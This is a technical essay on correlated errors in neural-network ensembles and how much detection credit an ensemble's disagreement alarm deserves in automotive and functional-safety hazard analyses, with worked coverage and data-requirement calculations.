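A network can also learn a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. If most training photographs of a computer mouse also show a keyboard, a network may report a keyboard when it sees only a mouse. Every member trains on the same pictures, so all of them can learn the same shortcut. Peychev and colleagues treat an error as a spurious correlation when a model predicts a class that often appears with the correct one but isn't in the image. They found that these errors affect man-made objects much more than animals and plants.

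Texture is another such feature, because it usually identifies an object in ordinary photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues gave objects the wrong texture, networks with different architectures made very similar errors, while people's errors hardly overlapped with the networks'.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter offer a more general account. They found that networks with more features in common also tend to share more mistakes. They defined a network's features as the 50 main directions in which the activity of its last hidden layer varies across images, and they grouped features from different networks whose activity was strongly correlated. Their 20 networks, which differed in their training images as well as their seeds, had 1,000 features in total, and these formed 680 groups. A few of the features were very common in the images and many were rare.

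Jiang, Baek and Kolter's simplified model can be used to estimate how much shared features weaken a comparator. It has two classes, and each network guesses when it recognises none of an image's features. Their simulations assume that two guessing networks agree 90% of the time if they share any features. Both are then wrong on 45% of the images on which both guess, compared with 25% if they guessed independently. With the simulations' default values, the model's formulas give each network an error rate of about 15.5%, close to that of the real networks. Two networks are wrong together on about 9.7% of images, so a comparator catches only about 38% of one network's errors.

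However, this account mainly explains joint errors that a confidence alarm could catch, because a network that has to guess should have low confidence. In the real data, images with many rare features, such as unusual objects or viewpoints, tended to get low confidence, while those with a few common features tended to get high confidence. A shared confident error is therefore more likely when an image contains a common feature of the wrong class, since nearly every member will have learned that feature and should respond to it with high confidence.

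Language models seem to err in similar ways. For two of the five Colombian questions that every model missed, the correct option was "both" or "none". Manrique and colleagues found that models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option over such answers.

Adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, also often transfer from one network to another.

### Situations missing from the training data

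Changing the seed cannot supply examples of a situation that is missing from the training data. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of classes will always be wrong about an object outside that list. An alarm goes off only if the members choose different wrong labels or become unsure.

Ensemble members often assign an unfamiliar object to the nearest familiar class. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species that ImageNet doesn't include. The official label is "coral reef", after the background, but a network classified the fish as a rock beauty, another reef fish. To identify such errors automatically, the researchers find the ten most similar training images and check whether any belongs to the same family of classes as the network's answer. Members may agree on these errors because they trained on the same images, so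 the unfamiliar fish has the same nearest neighbours for all of them.

In the bacterial DNA test by Ovadia and colleagues, more than 35% of the predictions that a seed-only ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When an ensemble of ten gives a class an average probability of at least 0.9, at most one member can prefer another class. At least nine members therefore shared each of these errors, although a comparator sensitive to a single dissenting label might have caught some of them.

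This result limits the argument that members disagree wherever the training data don't determine the answer. In the DNA test, the training data had no examples of most of the test classes, yet the ensemble was often confident and wrong. Members disagree only if their training leads them to different answers, and it may not when a new class resembles a known one.

Language models can lack facts in the same way. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a Colombian Constitutional Court ruling from 2024. Manrique and colleagues think the ruling came too late for the models' training data, though this is uncertain for the newest models in the panel. They suggest giving models access to authoritative sources, which would supply the missing fact to every member.

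### Inputs far from the training data

An input can also lie far outside the range of the training examples without resembling any of them. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the data in any one direction, the input stays within a single piece, and the difference between two classes' scores usually grows in proportion to distance. With two classes and a score difference of g, the network's confidence is:

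1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A difference of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%. The network's confidence gets this high because it extends a trend, even though there were no training examples nearby.

Members can extend different trends beyond the training data, in which case a comparator detects the problem. They are more likely to agree if the data show a clear trend in one direction. Suppose an ensemble learns from patients aged 20 to 60 that the risk of a disease rises with age. If someone types an age of 600 by mistake, every member may predict the disease with near certainty.

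Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, discuss this risk for networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They note that an ensemble never directly compares a new input with its training data. If the members have converged on very similar solutions, their predictions will differ little even when they are wrong.

As an alternative, they attached a Gaussian process to a network that predicts airflow around cars. The Gaussian process measures how far a new car's features lie from those of the training cars. When the training cars were fastbacks, its uncertainty was higher at the rear of cars with other body shapes, especially estates. But it can miss an unfamiliar shape if the network gives that shape features similar to those of a familiar one. Several ensemble members could make the same mistake for the same reason.

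In the airflow tests, the ensemble also tended to be more uncertain where its errors were larger, so disagreement was a useful sign of error. The graph networks that Vieira and colleagues trained to predict traffic speeds are a clearer case of failure, since their members agreed even far from the measured points.

### Faults upstream of every member

All members can also fail because something went wrong before the input reached them. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty road, every member will classify the road as empty, which is correct for the image but may no longer be true of the road itself. The image is clear and similar to the training data, so nothing in it makes the members disagree or lowers their confidence.

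There is little direct evidence on how ensembles behave with faulty sensors. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, come close with tests of 14 models that combine text, images and sound. These models again come from different developers and are not a seed-only ensemble. Kang and colleagues took 273 multiple-choice questions and removed words, added visual noise or silenced parts of the audio, while trying to keep the material understandable to people. They then measured how much the models' sets of wrong answers overlapped:

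overlap = questions both models got wrong / questions at least one got wrong

The average overlap between pairs of models was 0.17 on undamaged inputs, 0.42 with the most harmful combination of damaged text and images, and 0.49 when the sound was damaged as well. The number of questions that at least ten models got wrong rose from 17 on undamaged inputs to 103 with damaged text and images, and to 122 with damaged sound added.

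Part of this increase would occur even if the models erred independently. Two independent models with the same error rate ε have an expected overlap of about ε/(2 − ε), which is 0.15 at an error rate of 26% and 0.25 at 40%. The figure for undamaged inputs is also doubtful, because the models' published accuracies imply about 1,000 errors between them, while the published overlap counts are consistent with at most 588. The models seem to share many errors on damaged inputs, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

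People checking a sample found that the original answer was still defensible for only about 85% of the most heavily damaged questions. On those questions, accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points for the models and 4.6 for people, so missing information doesn't explain the models' whole drop.

Kang and colleagues counted questions that models got wrong, whether or not the models gave the same answer. They measured confidence for four models by asking each to rate its confidence in its answers as low, medium or high. The share of wrong answers with high confidence rose from 11.5% to 28.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 23.4% to 35.2% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Most wrong answers were still rated low or medium, so a confidence alarm could have caught them. A frozen camera is harder to detect than these inputs because its picture shows no damage.

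Wind and colleagues tested a shared source that looked normal. In one condition, they retrieved text from a radiology website for each question and gave the same text to every model. In another, the models received a short explanation that a clinician had written with the correct answer in mind, plus one distracting sentence. The table shows results for three of the panels.

| Panel of three models | Information supplied | Majority vote wrong | All three give the same wrong answer |
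|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, different developers | None | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Mid-sized, different developers | Retrieved text | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Mid-sized, different developers | Clinician's explanation | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Large, different developers | None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Large, different developers | Retrieved text | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Large, different developers | Clinician's explanation | 5.0% | 2.0% |
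| Three sizes of Qwen3 | None | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | Retrieved text | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | Clinician's explanation | 6.0% | 1.5% |

With retrieved text, the panel of large models made fewer errors overall but gave the same wrong answer more often. Unanimous errors rose from about half of the vote's mistakes to more than two-thirds. Text that points towards the wrong option could cause this, but the change is only four questions out of 200, and the Qwen3 panel moved in the opposite direction. The clinician's explanation reduced unanimous errors in all three panels, so a shared source can prevent joint failures as well as cause them. When all three models agree, a reader can't tell from their answers alone whether the source was right.

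## How much detection credit an ensemble earns in a hazard analysis

A safety engineer who relies on an ensemble has to decide how much credit to give it, meaning how much its alarm is assumed to reduce the risk. If the engineer gives too much credit, the analysis will overlook failures that raise no alarm, but giving too little wastes a detector that catches many real errors.

### Ratings, coverage and the beta factor

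An ensemble's comparator runs while the system is operating, so in an automotive failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) its credit belongs under the monitoring rating, not the detection rating. In the handbook that the American and German car industries publish jointly, the detection rating covers tests that developers run before release, such as checking a network's answers against labelled images. The monitoring rating, which is part of a supplementary analysis, covers how reliably the system or its driver notices a fault in operation and responds in time. Both ratings run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

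Functional safety standards express the same idea as a percentage. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term diagnostic coverage:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

By convention, engineers grade coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%), both under IEC 61508 and under ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. IEC (2010) includes a worked example of the calculation in its guidelines. If every error is dangerous, the rate of silent failures is:

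silent failure rate = error rate × (1 − coverage)

Coverage affects how much safety a developer can claim. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and for a system that acts only on demand, each level requires a probability of failure ten times lower than the level below. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) confirms that the calculation of this probability takes credit for diagnostics. Raising coverage from 0% to 90% cuts undetected failures by a factor of ten, which is roughly the difference between neighbouring levels.

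Redundant channels need one more number, the beta factor β, which is the share of a channel's failures that hit all channels at once. If each of M channels fails with probability p, and the failures they don't share are independent, then:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^M

Extra channels shrink the last term but leave βp unchanged.

Engineers rarely measure β directly. Under IEC 61508, they usually derive it from the protective measures they have applied, as Govardhan Rao describes in *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System*. The method is meant for hardware, and the summary of the 2025 draft revision still describes it that way (IEC, 2025). An engineer who used it for an ensemble would have to assume that measures such as separate training data reduce β by a known amount. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues give little reason to assume this,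 since changing the architecture hardly affected the error correlation.

The reasoning behind the beta factor is still useful. Rausand's *Risk Assessment* divides a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the root cause. For an ensemble, the root cause might be a mislabelled type of road sign, and the coupling factor would be the training set that all members share.

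### One component, three claims

Suppose each member of an ensemble misreads 1 road sign in 100. The car uses one member's answer, and the comparator raises an alarm whenever another member disagrees. On 30% of that first member's errors, all the others give the same wrong answer with high confidence, so β is 0.3. The table compares three claims about this component.

| Claim | Members | Coverage | Silent failures per million signs |
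|---|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 2 | 99% | 100 |
| Independent channels | 5 | 99.999999% | 0.0001 |
| No credit | any number | 0% | 10,000 |
| Measured credit | 2 | about 70% | about 3,050 |
| Measured credit | 5 | 70% | 3,000 |

With measured credit, about 3 in 1,000 outputs are silent failures, however many members the developer adds. Assuming that five members fail independently understates this rate by a factor of 30 million. Giving no credit overstates it by a factor of only about three, and overstating it is safe.

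A coverage of 70% falls in the low band. The 30% of errors it misses is only an illustrative figure, and real ensembles can miss more. In the ImageNet tests by Meding and colleagues, all 13 networks shared up to about 46% of an average member's errors.

If the members run on separate processors, an engineer can still give the usual credit for redundancy against hardware faults.

### False alarms and the threshold

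The 70% in this example applies only if the comparator raises an alarm on any difference. Suppose that setting also flags 2% of correct answers. A developer who finds this too disruptive can require a larger disagreement before the alarm goes off. The next table gives illustrative results for 1,000 signs, of which the member misreads 10.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Silent failures | False alarms | Coverage |
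|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 7 | 3 | 20 | 70% |
| Moderate disagreement | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Strong disagreement | 4 | 6 | 2 | 40% |

No threshold catches the three shared errors. The developer can only choose how many of the other seven to catch and how many false alarms to accept in return. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold and false alarm rate.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, examines the safety requirements for a network that detects stop signs. One requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. If the comparator's alarm makes the car brake, the same hazard applies and needs its own line in the worksheet.

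The false-alarm rate also depends on how often the system makes a decision. If 2% of frames triggered a false alarm, a camera that delivers 20 frames a second would produce 24 false alarms a minute. Developers can require the disagreement to last for several frames, much as the Boeing 737 displays its sensor warning only after ten seconds. This filters out brief disagreements but delays the response to real errors. In Hawkins's example, the car has to recognise a stop sign early enough to brake comfortably, so an alarm that comes too late for that earns no detection credit.

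The developer should also fix the threshold before the final test, because choosing the value that performs best on the test data makes the measured coverage too high. Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit new conditions, such as the corrupted photographs that Rosales and colleagues used.

### Evidence for a coverage claim

To measure coverage, a developer collects inputs on which the system was wrong and counts how many raised an alarm. Suppose all n of them did. If the true coverage were only c, this would happen with probability cⁿ. To claim coverage of at least c at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough errors to make that probability 5% or less:

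cⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Coverage claimed | Errors needed if all were caught | Errors needed if one was missed | Labelled inputs needed if all were caught, at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | about 600 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | about 2,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | about 29,900 |

Collecting even a few hundred errors from an accurate network takes many labelled inputs. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 299 errors takes about 3 million.

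With a true coverage of 70%, the road-sign ensemble would almost certainly fail the test for 90%, because the chance that it catches all 29 errors is about 1 in 31,000. If the developer collected 100 errors and the comparator caught 70, the result would support a claim of just under 62% coverage at 95% confidence, which is barely enough for the low band.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in successive video frames are not. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) note in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can cause errors in many consecutive measurements. If a network misreads one sign in 29 consecutive frames and the comparator catches every misreading, the developer has evidence from roughly one independent error.

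Berk and colleagues also warn against reading 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the system meets its target. Suppose a fifth of the systems tested are good enough, and that good systems pass half the time and bad ones 5% of the time. Nearly 30% of the systems that pass will then be bad. Likewise, if most ensembles have coverage well below 90%, detecting all 29 errors in a test is less reassuring than it sounds. Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with what engineers already believe about such systems.

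The errors used to measure coverage also have to come from the conditions in which the system will work. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, makes this a key assumption of statistical testing (the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition is *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Suppose the comparator catches 80% of errors by day and 20% at night. If 90% of the test errors come from daytime, the measured coverage is 74%. If half of the errors in actual use happen at night, the actual coverage is 50%.

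The technical report recommends adding extra examples of rare but serious events to the tests. This is sensible because a test might otherwise contain none, but the developer then has to reweight the results before claiming an overall coverage figure.

Reweighting cannot account for a situation that is missing from the test set. If the measured coverage is 90%, but a tenth of the errors in use come from an unforeseen situation in which all members give the same wrong answer, the real coverage is 81%. Operating records can reveal such cases only if someone checks outputs that raised no alarm. In the road-sign example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged signs would contain about three silent failures.

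Wrong test labels, by contrast, can make the measured coverage too low. Rechecking the labels of apparent silent failures takes fairly little work, because there are few of them.

### Proving that errors are nearly uncorrelated

A developer might hope to avoid much of this testing by showing that each member is fairly reliable and that their errors are nearly independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this would take. For two networks that each have a small error rate p and an error correlation ρ:

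P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

The joint error rate stays close to the p² of independent channels only if ρ is about as small as p. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, which would be a remarkably low correlation for two networks, the joint rate is about 11 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for independent channels.

To test a complete system directly, a developer needs about 3/q inputs without a single failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below q. This is the same formula as for coverage, applied to rare failures. If two channels are independent, each needs a failure rate of only √q, which takes far less data to show. But the developer first has to show that ρ is no larger than about √q. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs N, so this requires:

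z / √N ≤ √q, so N ≥ z²/q

The confidence level determines z. Gottschalk and colleagues use a z² of about 2.7, which is the value for a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% limit gives about 3.8. With either value, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

The following table applies the formulas to a target of one joint failure in a million inputs.

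| What the developer has to show | Labelled inputs needed |
|---|---|
| The whole system meets the target | 3.0 million |
| Each of two channels fails less than once in 1,000 inputs | 7,400 in total |
| The error correlation is below 0.001 | 2.7 million |

The 7,400 inputs are enough only if the errors are already known to be independent. Otherwise, showing that two networks are almost never wrong together requires testing enough inputs to reveal any joint errors that do occur. This conclusion doesn't depend on the correlation formula, which is an approximation that works poorly for very rare events.

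Measuring coverage doesn't reduce the data needed either, though splitting the claim into an error rate and a coverage makes it easier to understand. Supporting a claim of high coverage c takes about 3/(1 − c) errors, and finding each error takes about 1/p inputs. The total is 3/(p(1 − c)), or three divided by the silent failure rate. To reach one silent failure in a million with a network that errs once in 1,000, the developer would have to prove 99.9% coverage, which takes 2,995 errors, all of them caught, and about 3 million inputs.

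Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly proving that an automated car's perception meets a standard well above that of human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent channels would cut the total to 52 million frames, but a correlation of just 0.01 between the channels would raise it to about 37 billion. Most correlations in their experiments were above 0.5.

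Berk and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a simulated example with several sensors and a majority vote, finding that road testing could be feasible if the sensors' errors depended only weakly on one another. The two results are compatible because different sensors might meet that condition, whereas networks that read the same image generally have not.

### Standards for redundant networks

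Published standards give developers little basis for a coverage figure. According to Ashmore and colleagues, IEC 61508 requires a common cause analysis of software wherever a design depends on independence, but there is no standard way to assess how much protection a design provides. They also report that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats the degree of difference between two versions as usually unmeasurable. Aircraft developers therefore tend to use a second version in addition to the work they would have done anyway. An ensemble could similarly improve safety without reducing the tests that each network has to pass.

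ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes independently trained models as unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. This conflicts with most measurements on ensembles whose members differ only in random seed. Its other advice on redundant networks is more careful. It recommends that developers combine redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also recommends that, if a safety argument depends on redundancy, they show by testing and simulation that the networks have no common cause failures.

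No ensemble could meet that last requirement, because a finite test can't show that common failures never happen. Such a test can put an upper limit on how often they happen, which is all the measured-credit calculation needs.

For road vehicles, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) recommends redundancy, among other measures. Hawkins adds that developers have to argue that their chosen measures are effective and report the kinds of input on which the AI system is known to fall short. Shared errors found in testing would belong in that report.

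*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap at an earlier stage. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. Without that error rate, they can't tell whether 3 silent failures in 1,000 are too many. ISO has marked the specification for revision.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough, which fairly describes a shared confident error. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reports that the standard has an annex section on machine learning, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

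Firmer rules may come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification in several parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, states that the first part will set requirements for the architecture of safety systems that use AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

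### Entries in the worksheet

Someone who counts disagreement as detection would enter the road-sign ensemble's comparator as a monitor with 70% coverage. Supporters of this view don't need to claim 99% or more, because they don't assume that the members' errors are independent. They would probably add that the alarm takes little extra work once the developer has trained several members for accuracy.

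Someone who rejects the comparison with redundant channels would give an ensemble no detection credit until the developer had measured silent failures under realistic conditions. The comparator clearly catches some errors, but its coverage could be 70% on a test set and much lower in fog or on foreign roads, and nobody would be warned of the drop.

Supporters of designed diversity would try to earn more credit by changing the design. If separate sensors halved the shared portion of errors from 30% to 15%, coverage would rise to 85% and silent failures would fall to 1.5 in 1,000. But if the new design also doubled each member's error rate to 2%, silent failures would return to 3 in 1,000, even though coverage would still be 85%. An engineer should therefore compare designs by their silent failure rates.

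An FMEA already has a way to handle much of this disagreement, because engineers list each failure mode on its own line:

| Failure mode | Rate per 1,000 signs | Monitoring by the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| The member in use misreads the sign and another member differs | 7 | Effective |
| All members misread the sign in the same way | 3 | None |
| The comparator raises an alarm on a correct answer | 20 | Not applicable |

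A single line with 70% coverage hides that the comparator offers no protection against one kind of failure. If the shared error has its own line, it gets the worst monitoring rating, which prompts the engineer to look for another safeguard. The three sides would still argue about the rates, but they could settle much of it with data.

The worksheet should also account for severity. If the seven detected errors are mostly confusions between two parking signs and the three shared errors are missed stop signs, the coverage of dangerous failures is close to zero.

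### Credit for accuracy and detection

Most developers use an ensemble's averaged answer rather than a single member's. Averaging lowers the error rate, but an analyst may then count that benefit twice.

Suppose averaging five members reduces the errors in the road-sign example from 10 to 5 per 1,000. The three shared errors remain, because averaging identical answers changes nothing. On the other two, most members are wrong but at least one differs, so the comparator raises an alarm. It now catches two of the five errors, a coverage of 40%.

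| Calculation | Error rate | Coverage | Silent failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's answer | 1% | 70% | 3 |
| Averaged answer | 0.5% | 40% | 3 |
| Averaged answer with one member's coverage | 0.5% | 70% | 1.5 |

The last line is wrong because it combines the averaged answer's lower error rate with a coverage measured on one member's errors, which gives half the true number of silent failures. This mistake is easy to make if one team measures accuracy and another measures detection. Averaging has already corrected many of the errors on which members disagreed, and those are also the easiest for a comparator to catch. A developer can take credit for both benefits only by measuring coverage on the errors of the answer the system uses.

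An alarm on low confidence often catches the same errors as the comparator, so their combined coverage has to be measured in a test with both switched on.

### Monitors that don't share the training data

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 calls for independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage. A comparator is hardly independent of the ensemble, so only a monitor that uses other information could catch the three shared errors in the example.

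Egawa and Mariani describe three ways to make an AI component safer. If engineers can build a simpler backup without AI, the system can switch to it when it detects unsafe conditions. If they know which actions are safe, a supervisor can limit the system to those actions. Egawa and Mariani present redundant networks as the option when neither is possible. Limits have an advantage over any detector because they work even when nobody knows the network is wrong. If a robot arm's speed is capped at a safe level near people, the cap holds even if every network in the ensemble misses the person.

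The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* is separate from the AI component and checks its behaviour against formal specifications while the system runs. The monitor is supposed to detect silent failures and put the system into a safe state. Engineers derive the specifications from safety goals, so a mislabelled class in the training data doesn't automatically carry over to the monitor. But the monitor can only detect behaviour that violates a specification, and misreading a stop sign as a different valid sign may not violate any.

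For road signs, a map provides another source of information. Hawkins suggests that a car could use its GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that location. He intends this to catch false detections, but comparing the estimate with the ensemble's output could also reveal a sign that all members missed. The map will sometimes be out of date, which adds false alarms, but the roadworks and new signs that make it outdated have little to do with what confuses a neural network. Hawkins's system also rejects images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a visibly damaged sensor, before they reach the network.

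The credit for such a monitor depends on how many of the ensemble's silent failures it catches. Suppose that, of the 10 errors per 1,000 signs, it detects the seven that the comparator already catches and two more. One silent failure per 1,000 remains, more than three times the 0.3 that multiplying the two miss rates, 30% and 10%, would give. To measure the additional credit directly, the developer would have to collect shared errors and test the monitor on them.

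Bloomfield and colleagues consider some form of trusted checker essential for a high level of safety in automated vehicles. A separate checker can still share causes of failure with the ensemble. A map and a network may both follow a specification that leaves out temporary signs, and a rule that relies on the ensemble's camera will fail when that camera freezes.
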